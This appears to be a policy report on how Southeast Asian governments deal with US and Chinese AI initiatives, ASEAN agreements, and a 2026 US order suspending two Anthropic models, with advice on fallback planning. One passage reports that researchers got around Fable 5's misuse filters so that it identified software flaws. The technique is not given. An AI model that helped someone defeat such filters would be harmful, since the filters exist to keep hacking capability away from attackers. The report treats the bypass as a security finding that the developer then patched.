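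On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed another San Francisco Declaration, and Singapore was again the only Southeast Asian signatory. The declaration proposes five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and secure industrial hubs. The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much, if any, the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Even the full amount would build less than seven megawatts of AI data centre at Epoch AI's estimate of costs.

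The US government is also promoting the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of American companies package chips, cloud services, models and applications together, and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption* reports that the aim is to make American technology the "gold standard for AI worldwide".

A complete package of servers, cloud and model should appeal to a ministry with few engineers, since one group of suppliers has to make all the parts work together. But every part comes under the same government's laws, so the ministry could lose all of them at once if that government blocked access, whereas a ministry that buys the parts separately can replace one that is blocked.

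### What Beijing offers

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A council will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. The organisation plans to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations' work on AI.

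Seven of Southeast Asia's eleven states had joined by August:

| Joined on 16 July 2026 | Joined on 31 July 2026 | Not members by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste |

Some countries sent more senior officials to the signing than others. Laos sent its deputy prime minister and Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The acting head of Vietnam's embassy in Beijing signed for Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That may reflect Hanoi's caution about China, or just which officials were in Beijing that day.

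The organisation has barely begun work. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, and a foreign ministry spokesman said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying it (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). Membership has therefore required little of these governments so far and brought them few benefits.

The practical offers come from China. In July Xi Jinping said China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download, and Chinese companies sell cloud services, surveillance cameras and data centres, often with cheap state-backed loans.

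### Does China have the better plan?

In *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, John Lee, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that a place in the supply chain does give smaller countries bargaining power, at least in the case of Southeast Asia's ten developing economies. He argues that the United States is trying to win by having the best technology, while China is trying to win by entering the market early with products that are good enough.

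Lee says most governments in the region fear missing the AI boom more than dependence on China. A cheap system that a company can install this year is therefore more attractive than a better one that arrives later and costs more. Chinese companies also work through local partners. Alibaba Cloud, for example, has an agreement with the Indonesian technology company Indonet, which sells Alibaba's services and builds them into its own products. As Indonet grows, leaving Alibaba becomes more expensive.

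Lee expects this presence to turn into influence over technical standards, and eventually over the rules for AI. He compares it with solar panels and electric cars, which companies in richer countries developed first and Chinese companies came to dominate.

Google, which sells AI and cloud services in the region, sponsored Lee's research. His argument doesn't depend on the sponsorship, but his conclusion that the United States must do more to compete suits Google.

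Lee's figures are also less decisive than his title suggests. Between 2010 and 2021, American investors made more AI-related deals in Southeast Asia, but Chinese investors put in more money. Lee says there was no clear leader, and the data stop before ChatGPT appeared. He also notes that Vietnam and the Philippines see China as a military threat and are far more wary of its technology than their neighbours are.

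IANS's *Southeast Asian nations adopting China's digital tech* (2026) reports Ilaria Carrozza's finding that Southeast Asian governments buy Chinese hardware but write their own rules. Indonesia's cyber agency bases its guidance on an international standard for information security. Malaysia developed its cybersecurity rules in response to work at the United Nations and gets training from Canadian companies and EU programmes. These examples concern cybersecurity, so they don't settle the question for AI, but they show that a country can buy a great deal of Chinese equipment without adopting Chinese rules.

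Lee also overstates how much open models lock countries in. A ministry that has downloaded Alibaba's Qwen can replace it with Google's Gemma after some testing, and AI Singapore has changed the foreign models underneath SEA-LION several times. Cloud contracts and camera networks are much harder to leave, because an agency would have to move its data or replace equipment across a whole city. Lee's warning is most convincing for these systems, and for Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, where few Western companies compete for the work.

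### Hedging, and what it can cost

Most of the region's governments would rather hedge by taking something from both sides. Singapore does this best. It signed the Pax Silica declarations and stayed out of the Shanghai organisation, but it still lets Chinese companies do business and research in the country. Lee gives the example of StarHub, a Singapore telecoms company that works with Huawei and ZTE on niche or research projects but relies on Western and Japanese partners for key infrastructure. If relations with China soured, StarHub would lose some projects but could keep its network running.

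Vietnam is trying something similar with less money and fewer skilled staff. The technology company FPT runs its AI data centre on Nvidia chips but offers models through its own domestic cloud, and other Vietnamese developers have built language models for local use. Fulcrum judges such efforts across the region only partly successful, because countries that adapt foreign technology still depend on it. Joint hedging might work better, but governments would have to agree on much more than they do now.

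Neither the United States nor China is comfortable with customers who deal with both. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* says the region's governments must decide whether to align their technology with one side and how to stop companies from diverting restricted chips. Malaysia is determined not to take sides, according to The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026). That neutrality makes diversion harder to prevent, because a country that welcomes both American suppliers and Chinese customers is a convenient place to pass chips from one to the other.

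Signing the San Francisco Declaration did not exempt Singapore's operators from new US chip controls. Singapore signed on 15 November 2026, and one of the declaration's aims is to combat the unauthorised transfer of sensitive technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The next day, the US Commerce Department announced its new licence rule for chips, which covers Singapore's own operators but exempts American companies there.

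Washington does not seem to have based its list on countries' diplomatic choices. Of the four Southeast Asian countries on it, Indonesia and Malaysia had joined the Chinese organisation, while Singapore and Thailand had not. Singapore joined the American initiative but did not receive an exemption. Eleven months after signing a declaration that promised to try to provide access, it was asking Washington for that access.

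## What can Southeast Asian countries gain by acting together?

All four Southeast Asian countries on Washington's chip list belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN's leaders met in Manila within days of the announcement, but each government responded on its own. The association's eleven members have about 680 million people, twice as many as the United States, so AI companies and foreign governments would have good reason to take a joint request seriously.

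### How ASEAN works

ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2012 its foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia, then the chair, would not accept wording on the South China Sea. Members also pay equal shares of the secretariat's running costs, although Singapore's income per head is nearly forty times that of Laos, and this keeps the budget close to what the poorest members can afford.

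These rules favour voluntary guidelines over laws. Nachiappan (2026), in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, describes the argument that shared guidelines can keep national rules from diverging without demanding more than the weaker members can manage.

ASEAN members that want to do more can go ahead without the others. In 2022 Laos began selling up to 100 megawatts of hydropower to Singapore through the Thai and Malaysian grids. ASEAN's leaders had called for a regional grid in 1997, so even this four-country link took 25 years.

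### What the members have agreed on AI

| Agreement | Date | Status in late 2026 | What members must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024, with a section on generative AI added in January 2025 | Published | Nothing, as it is advice |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) | Signed 14 November 2026 | Due to take effect in May 2027 | Follow common rules on digital trade, with exceptions |
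| AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) | Leaders' declaration, 26 October 2025 | Members are still setting it up | Cooperate voluntarily |

The guide is for organisations that build or use AI for commercial and other non-military purposes, according to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster. It covers who is accountable for a system, how closely people should supervise it, how to manage the data and what to tell users. These parts closely follow a framework that Singapore published in 2020. A hospital in Manila can use the guide as a checklist, but a patient harmed by the hospital's software cannot sue over a breach of the guide. In January 2025, digital ministers also approved a roadmap for responsible AI (Kao, 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*).

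The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is ASEAN's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy. It covers electronic payments, data, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Negotiations ran from September 2023 to May 2026. The agreement takes effect 180 days after signing, but governments also need approval at home. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify it.

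The terms on data matter most for AI. Companies that operate in several countries want to combine their customers' records, but some governments require companies to keep certain data within their borders. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said countries that are ready could open data flows in particular sectors first, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security.

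Those safeguards could be very broad. A year before the signing, JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, expected DEFA to copy the data terms of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade pact that lets each government judge for itself which restrictions it needs. If DEFA does the same, a member could keep almost any data at home by citing national security. Other members would probably not challenge it formally, because nobody used ASEAN's 2004 procedure for economic disputes in its first two decades.

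Public services may gain least. DFAT's *Chapter 10 Electronic Commerce*, from an earlier agreement among ASEAN, Australia and New Zealand, excludes government purchasing and nearly all information that governments hold. If DEFA's negotiators kept those exclusions, private clinics could use the new data rules but public hospitals could not.

The agreement's text was still not public in June 2026, according to techUK, a British industry association. The Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page reports that Philippine labour groups complained about this lack of transparency the day after the signing.

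The forecasts ASEAN cites for DEFA look far too optimistic. When the talks ended, ASEAN (2026) cited studies that project a regional digital economy of $1 trillion by 2030 on current trends and $2 trillion with DEFA. Cepeda cites a newer forecast by Google, Temasek and Bain of $368 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion by 2035. Reaching $2 trillion by 2030 from $368 billion in 2026 would require growth of 53% a year. The studies may count different things, but a treaty with this many exceptions is unlikely to make the digital economy twice as large by 2030 as it would otherwise be.

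The safety network is the least developed of the three. It is meant to pool expertise, spread good practice and support ASEAN's existing working group on AI, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders' declaration is not binding and left ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would fund it. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the network and Malaysia announced that its secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

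The US-ASEAN Business Council had expected the headquarters to open in early 2026, but in July ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising that the network "will be formally established within this year" (*SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). So a welfare office that needs help testing software cannot yet count on the network.

### Singapore's year in the chair

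Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in Jakarta in June 2026 that Singapore would help more small firms, workers and governments use AI. The country will put more money into shared language models, governance toolkits and training, according to Baharudin (2026) in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. The plan builds on work by the Philippines, the 2026 chair, which was drafting a leaders' declaration on AI for small firms.

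A twelve-person furniture maker in Bandung could hardly commission a chatbot that answers customers in Vietnamese. If a shared model already handled Vietnamese and a toolkit explained how to check its answers, the firm would mainly have to supply its catalogue.

Teo also wants to make it easier to move data across borders. The furniture maker can already use ASEAN's Model Contractual Clauses, ready-made terms for sending personal data to another member country. Companies surveyed for the Singapore FinTech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) wanted consistent rules across the region, and the association called on governments to promote the clauses more. These companies would benefit from freer data flows, and the survey does not show what customers want.

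Southeast Asian countries are more likely to get the shared tools than the data rules, because Singapore can pay for a language model itself but needs its neighbours' consent to move their data, and some of them are wary. Teo argued that countries should not try to own every layer of AI but concentrate on governing it well and choosing their own partners. In November the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, urged ASEAN to build its own technology and protect its data sovereignty, according to Astro Awani's *ASEAN perlu perkukuh keupayaan teknologi sendiri, lindungi kedaulatan data*. The two positions are partly compatible, but Singapore is a hub for data centres and cables, so its neighbours may suspect that "free flow" would mostly mean data flowing to Singapore.

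### What could they share?

Language data is the easiest thing to pool, because one country can use a text without leaving less for the others. Several languages, including Malay and Tamil, are also spoken in more than one country. Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models built for Southeast Asian languages, is the working example. ASEAN and Japan have agreed to cooperate on models that take the region's languages into account, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

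Text is hard to collect because publishers, broadcasters and ministries own much of the best text and have little reason to give it away. Tests are easier to produce because people can write them from scratch. Writing a Khmer or Lao test as long as the 3,920-item Burmese one would take about 1,300 hours if two native speakers each spent ten minutes on every item. That would be a good use of a small regional budget.

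Contract terms are a better reason for Southeast Asian countries to buy AI together than discounts are. Singapore's contracts stop providers from keeping officials' data, and Laos would struggle to get the same terms alone. A discount would be worth little, because if prices keep falling 13-fold a year, 20% off saves about as much as waiting a month.

Joint purchasing has lasted for decades in Latin America, where the Pan American Health Organization has run a fund since the late 1970s that buys vaccines for dozens of countries. Every country pays the same price for a given vaccine. AI is harder to buy jointly because ministries differ in their languages, data rules and purchasing laws, whereas Peru and Honduras can use the same measles vaccine. ASEAN governments could start with a standard contract that any member may use, which would need no joint budget.

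Governments could also accept each other's AI test results. A developer would then need to test a system only once, and countries with few specialists could rely on testers in Singapore or Malaysia. ASEAN members agreed in 2002 to accept each other's test reports on electrical goods, and Singapore has similar arrangements with Finland and Germany for the security of smart devices.

Unlike a kettle, an AI model may be changed by its developer every few months after it is tested. A chatbot that passes in English may also fail in Khmer. A certificate would therefore have to name the version and the languages tested, and expire when either changes. Legal differences may be a smaller problem than they look, since Vietnam could keep its binding rules for high-risk systems and still accept a foreign laboratory's measurements as evidence.

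Shared computing power would help the smallest members most. At the earlier estimate of 104 servers for 150,000 officers, a government with 15,000 officers would need about ten. But keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes about five people, whether for ten servers or a hundred. Sharing would do less to keep the servers busy, because nearly all the region's offices are in time zones within about an hour of each other and would send their requests during the same hours.

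A group of European countries shares LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. They paid for it together with the European Union, and each country gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. To build an ASEAN version, members would need to agree on whose courts could demand the data. They would also do better to put it in Vietnam or the Philippines than in one of the four countries on the US list, where its chips would need a licence.

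### One voice toward providers

At the November summit, Anwar said that global technology companies must not dictate how AI develops or who governs it (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026). Indonesia had called for a joint ASEAN framework in June, warning that unequal access to AI could widen the region's gaps (Astro Awani, *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama*, 2026).

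A joint position could win terms that no member can get alone, such as a minimum notice period before a provider withdraws a service. The closest example of success is the three-country ban on Grok, which ended when xAI added restrictions. Governments elsewhere were also pressing the company, so the three countries cannot take all the credit.

Members compete for the same data centres, however, and lean toward different powers, with Singapore in Pax Silica and seven others in China's rival organisation. Malaysia also used the Manila meetings to ask for closer cooperation with China on AI rules, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Members seem able to agree on a common demand on one narrow subject, such as notice periods, but not on a common policy on American and Chinese technology.

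Turobov (2025) concludes in *ASEAN’s AI ‘Third Way’ is a masterclass in geopolitical strategy* that ASEAN has already become "an active rule-shaper" and a pivotal force in global AI policy. This conclusion is based on a Cambridge analysis of 85 ASEAN policy documents and communiqués from 2017 to 2024.

The documents are good evidence for the narrower finding that Southeast Asian countries consistently want to deal with both the United States and China. None of the 85 uses the language of an AI arms race, and ASEAN endorsed a statement on safe AI with the United States while also acknowledging China's initiative on AI governance.

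The documents are weak evidence of influence, because ASEAN wrote them all. To show influence, a researcher would have to find other governments copying ASEAN's rules, or companies changing their products because of them. The documents also don't show ASEAN's motives. Turobov reads the lack of formal AI ethics before 2023 as strategic patience, but a group that was slow to agree would have left the same record. The lack of hostile language may also partly result from consensus, since members tend to cut whatever one of them dislikes.

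ASEAN did not respond as a group to the November chip rule, a harder test of influence that came after the period Turobov studied.

### An Airbus for AI

Open Forum's *Putting the AI into Asia* describes a more ambitious proposal by Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, an "Airbus for AI". Airbus began in 1970 as a French and German project to build airliners that could compete with America's. In the AI version, the national AI laboratories of several middle powers would form a consortium with private companies. They would pool their computing power, and a joint team of engineers, policy specialists and product managers would build applications on shared open models.

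The consortium would sell these products as a public utility, which presumably means on similar terms to everyone and at prices close to cost. Taylor and Tan propose this because governments pay for open models and data, but large cloud companies are quicker to turn them into products and collect the income. They say that besides computing power, the plan needs laboratories that can work as one organisation, a regional policy on data, and skilled people.

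The plan discussed in Open Forum covers Australia, South Korea, India, Indonesia and Singapore, so it is not limited to ASEAN. In Fulcrum, Tobias Burgers and Tran Thao Nguyen suggest an ASEAN version, which might extend to regional chips and cloud services. They acknowledge that ASEAN is very different from the European Union and that its members would face uncomfortable choices.

Airbus's first customers were Air France and Lufthansa, both then under state control, so its governments could press them to buy. An AI consortium would need similar commitments from ministries, but ministries have not yet made them. Even Singapore did not build its officials' assistant on SEA-LION. Indonesia and Australia seem no more likely to adopt a product built jointly by several laboratories.

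Airbus also sold a product that aged slowly. Its first airliner, the A300, entered service in 1974 and stayed in production until 2007. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. An AI model can fall behind within a year, which is less time than several governments might need to agree on how to divide the work.

Supporters can answer that the consortium would sell applications and could replace the underlying model whenever a better one came out. This responds well to the worry about speed, but it does not solve the shortage of buyers. Their answer also suggests leaving out the jointly trained model, which would be the slowest and most expensive part.

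Before founding a consortium, governments could cheaply test whether it would have buyers. Three health ministries might promise to buy a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients in their languages, provided it beats the commercial alternatives in tests their own doctors run. A couple of laboratories could build it on an open model within months. If the ministries would not commit to even that order, there would be little point in founding the consortium.

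## What happens when a foreign provider cuts off access, and how can a government prepare?

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreigners from using its two newest models. A notice period of the kind ASEAN might one day negotiate would not have helped anyone that day. It was early Saturday morning in Singapore, and the models were gone before offices reopened on Monday. They stayed off for more than two weeks.

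### The suspension, by date

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department issued the order three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order probably included foreigners inside the country because American export law can treat showing them controlled technology as an export.

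Anthropic could not obey the order as written because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Accounts typically come with an email address and a payment card, neither of which shows citizenship. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's filters and got it to identify flaws in software. In its own tests, Anthropic found that many older models, including some from rivals, could identify the same flaws. The company therefore thought the order was unjustified, but it complied and trained a stricter filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

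On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The order was probably the first American export control on specific AI models rather than the chips they run on, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The diffusion rule would also have covered some models, but the government never enforced it. Foreign governments had spent years planning for limits on chips, but few had planned for suddenly losing access to a model.

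### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the Trump administration also slowed the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Citing security concerns, two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

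On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). After the Commerce Department ran more tests, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

Unlike Anthropic, which had received an order, OpenAI had received a request. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licences for new models. OpenAI complied but objected, in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. It may not have felt very free to refuse, having just watched a rival lose its best model overnight.

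Foreign buyers lost less in this case because no services could yet depend on an unreleased model. But for several days at the end of June, almost no foreign government could use the newest models from either company. Signing up with both as a precaution would not have helped a ministry get access to them.

### Who lost what

Most users of Fable 5 could go back to the models they had used the week before. Anthropic's other models remained available, including Opus 4.8, its strongest general model until that month. So did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few public services can have depended on it.

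The people who defend computer systems lost more. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. A water company that had been using it to search for flaws would have had to switch to a weaker tool.

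Foreign staff at American companies were also cut off, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the US government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, it restored access for American organisations first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its foreign partners.

In June, American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, which gave the US government a domestic reason to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* now advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check AI users' nationality. If providers build such checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and it might last much longer.

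### How other governments reacted

Britain had unusually good relations with Anthropic. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. Prime Minister Keir Starmer still spent the weekend lobbying for British access, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

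The House of Lords debated the suspension on 16 June. In the transcript published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. She said the aim was to control technologies that other countries cannot do without. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, wanted Britain to train its own model at a cost of millions of pounds rather than billions.

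Neither plan would have replaced Fable 5. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* says that no British model competes with the suspended ones and the gap will not close quickly. A cheap British model might be a backup for ordinary work, but ministries can already download strong open-weight models for that. A better reason to adopt Tarassenko's proposal would be to train people, as India and Germany are doing.

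The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was not a security risk and urged the swift adoption of measures to reduce its dependence on American and Asian technology, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, treated the suspension as the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long talked about.

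The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some European researchers wanted a large joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Contracts alone would not have helped in June, since the order overrode them. Trade policy might have helped, because chipmakers in America need Dutch machines. But a government would have to be willing to threaten the chip industry to regain access to a model it had used for three days.

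Leaders of the G7, seven rich democracies, met in France that week and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies keep access to the best American models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes President Macron leading the talks. Mark Carney of Canada drew a different lesson, telling reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

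Singapore's reaction was the calmest. An opposition member of parliament asked how the government would secure access to frontier models if the US imposed further restrictions, and how far behind the frontier would be acceptable for Singapore. MDDI (2026) answered on 7 July that frontier models help with specific work such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that this work is a small part of the demand for AI. It said capable models were already available for most other uses. The government would keep access to several providers, and it expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting who gets the best models.

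The ministry's answer fits what happened, since an officer drafting a reply about a home-repair grant would not have noticed the suspension. The answer is less reassuring for the agencies that protect power stations and hospitals, because attackers can ignore an export control. The ministry did not say how large a lag it would accept.

### Other ways to lose a service

An order from a foreign government is the most dramatic way to lose an AI service, but probably not the most common. Depending on a provider carries at least five other risks, all of which have already happened somewhere.

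**Prices can rise** with a new model, even while AI gets cheaper overall. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). When it came back in July, subscribers on most paid plans could use it within their ordinary limits for one week, then had to buy credits. An agency could avoid the increase by staying with Opus 4.8, but that would be harder if it had already redesigned its work around what only Fable 5 could do.

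Providers also withdraw old models. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.5 that October. Singapore's Pair, which ran on that model for a time, moved to a newer one. A team of engineers with its own tests can make that switch in two months, but a small ministry whose chatbot was built by a contractor it no longer employs may not be able to switch at all.

A model can also change while keeping its name. The stricter filter in the restored Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A government programmer could therefore get noticeably different help in July than on 10 June.

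Foreign courts and governments can claim data that a provider holds. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected users in other countries who had no part in the case, and it stayed in force until September. It did not cover business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data, which is a good reason to seek such contracts.

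Singapore's agencies insist on terms like these when they use commercial models. But with Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate attempts to get around the filters. Singapore's officials could not have put ordinary government data into the model without negotiating an exception. In April 2026 a member of parliament had asked whether a foreign government could compel vendors to disclose citizens' data. MDDI (2026) replied that the government uses international vendors because it wants the best technology, and that it has comprehensive safeguards.

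**Services break down.** On 18 November 2025 an internal error at Cloudflare, an American company that routes and protects a large share of web traffic, made many sites, including ChatGPT and Claude, unreachable for about three hours. An office that paid for one as a backup for the other could have lost both at once, because both relied on Cloudflare to reach their users.

Finally, people can lose skills that they hand over to software. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI tool, the doctors found such growths in 28% of examinations. After several months with the tool, they found them in only 22% of the examinations they did without it. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. Still, an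 office that plans to fall back on its own staff may find that they have lost some of the skills it needs.

### What 18 days without a model would cost

Pair is a useful example because of its size, though nobody has reported that it relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Its developers estimate that it saves officers 1.51 million hours a month. If a third of those hours depended on a model that a foreign government suspended, officers would lose about 503,000 hours of savings a month, or about 300,000 over 18 days.

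If officers had a fallback that took over when the main model failed and kept 80% of the value, the loss would shrink to about 60,000 hours.

If the team's estimate is too high by the same proportion as the British trade department's was before adjustment, the losses would be less than half what the team estimated.

| Estimate of time saved | Loss with no fallback | Loss with a fallback that keeps 80% | Hours the fallback rescues |
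|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 302,000 hours | 60,000 hours | 242,000 |
| Adjusted as in Britain | 129,000 hours | 26,000 hours | 103,000 |

At $40 an hour, the fallback would save between $4 million and $10 million worth of officers' time in an 18-day suspension. The earlier estimate was that a public service of 150,000 officers would need 104 servers, so a third of the work would need about 35. Renting their 280 or so chips around the clock would cost about $7 million a year. If the servers did nothing else, they would pay for themselves only if such a suspension happened in about three years out of four on the higher estimate of time saved, or nearly twice a year on the lower one.

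A government should therefore not keep a large cluster idle just so that staff can keep drafting letters with AI. But if a hospital uses AI to spot dangerous combinations of medicines, or an agency uses it to sort emergency calls, a day without it can do harm that no saving in staff time would offset. Those services should have their own reserve, which needs only a few machines.

### Which defence helps against which risk

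| Risk | Second provider | Open-weight model on own machines | Contract terms | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign government order | Only if it is from another country | Yes | Hardly | Yes, they speed up the switch |
| Price rise | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the contract lasts | No |
| Withdrawn version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Foreign claim on data | No, as one more company holds data | Yes | Partly | No |
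| Outage | Yes, unless the two share suppliers | Yes | Refunds at most | Yes |
| Loss of skill | No | No | No | Yes, if staff work without AI |

**A second provider** is the cheapest of these options to arrange, because agencies billed by the token pay almost nothing for a model they aren't using. Singapore and Australia already have the shared software that makes switching easy.

How much protection a second provider gives depends on whether the two fail for unrelated reasons. If each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour a year on average. That estimate doesn't hold if both depend on the same web company or the same government.

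Singapore's partnerships illustrate the problem of depending on foreign providers. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which committed more than S$300 million to the country, according to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* announced a similar agreement covering health research and other public uses. Microsoft signed an agreement on testing frontier models on 12 June, the same day as the order against Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026).

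These are sensible partners, and having several of them protects Singapore if any one company raises prices, has an outage or fails. They are all American, though, so at least one reserve should come from elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, or run on machines that the government controls.

### Building a fallback that works

Eleven days after the suspension, Roy Ka-Wei Lee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design outlined a design in which a small local or open model would handle routine questions, a frontier model would handle complex ones, and human officers would make sensitive decisions (*Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, The Straits Times, 2026). If one model became unavailable, another would take over, so the service might slow down or lose some features but would not collapse. Lee would include SEA-LION in the reserve.

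Making this work takes more preparation than downloading a model. The wheelchair-ramp question from the home-repair grant shows what else a government needs to have ready.

The agency needs a copy of the model's weights on its own storage, along with the software that runs it. A copy on an American cloud would still be available if the agency lost access to the main model, but not if an order also covered cloud services. A Thai or Malaysian ministry should also buy its machines well before it needs them, because buyers there now need an American licence to import advanced chips.

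Instructions tuned for one model may not suit another, so someone also has to rewrite the bot's instructions for the fallback model and store both versions.

The bot's search of the grant's rules can also break, because it relies on a model that turns text into numbers. If a foreign provider hosts that model and withdraws it, a replacement will produce numbers that cannot be compared with the stored ones, and the bot will find nothing useful until engineers reprocess every document. This model is easy to overlook because officers never see it. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use an open model for the search from the start and run it locally.

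Next, the shared layer has to detect the failure. It can send a simple test question every minute and switch to the reserve model when the answers stop or turn into error messages. It should also notify officers of the switch, so that they check replies more carefully, and record which model wrote each reply.

The agency also needs to know how good the fallback model is. It can test both models on a few hundred old questions with known answers. If the main model got 95 in 100 right and the fallback 88, an officer who checks each reply could still work with the fallback. A public chatbot whose replies nobody checks probably shouldn't switch. It could show people the relevant official page and a telephone number until the main model returned.

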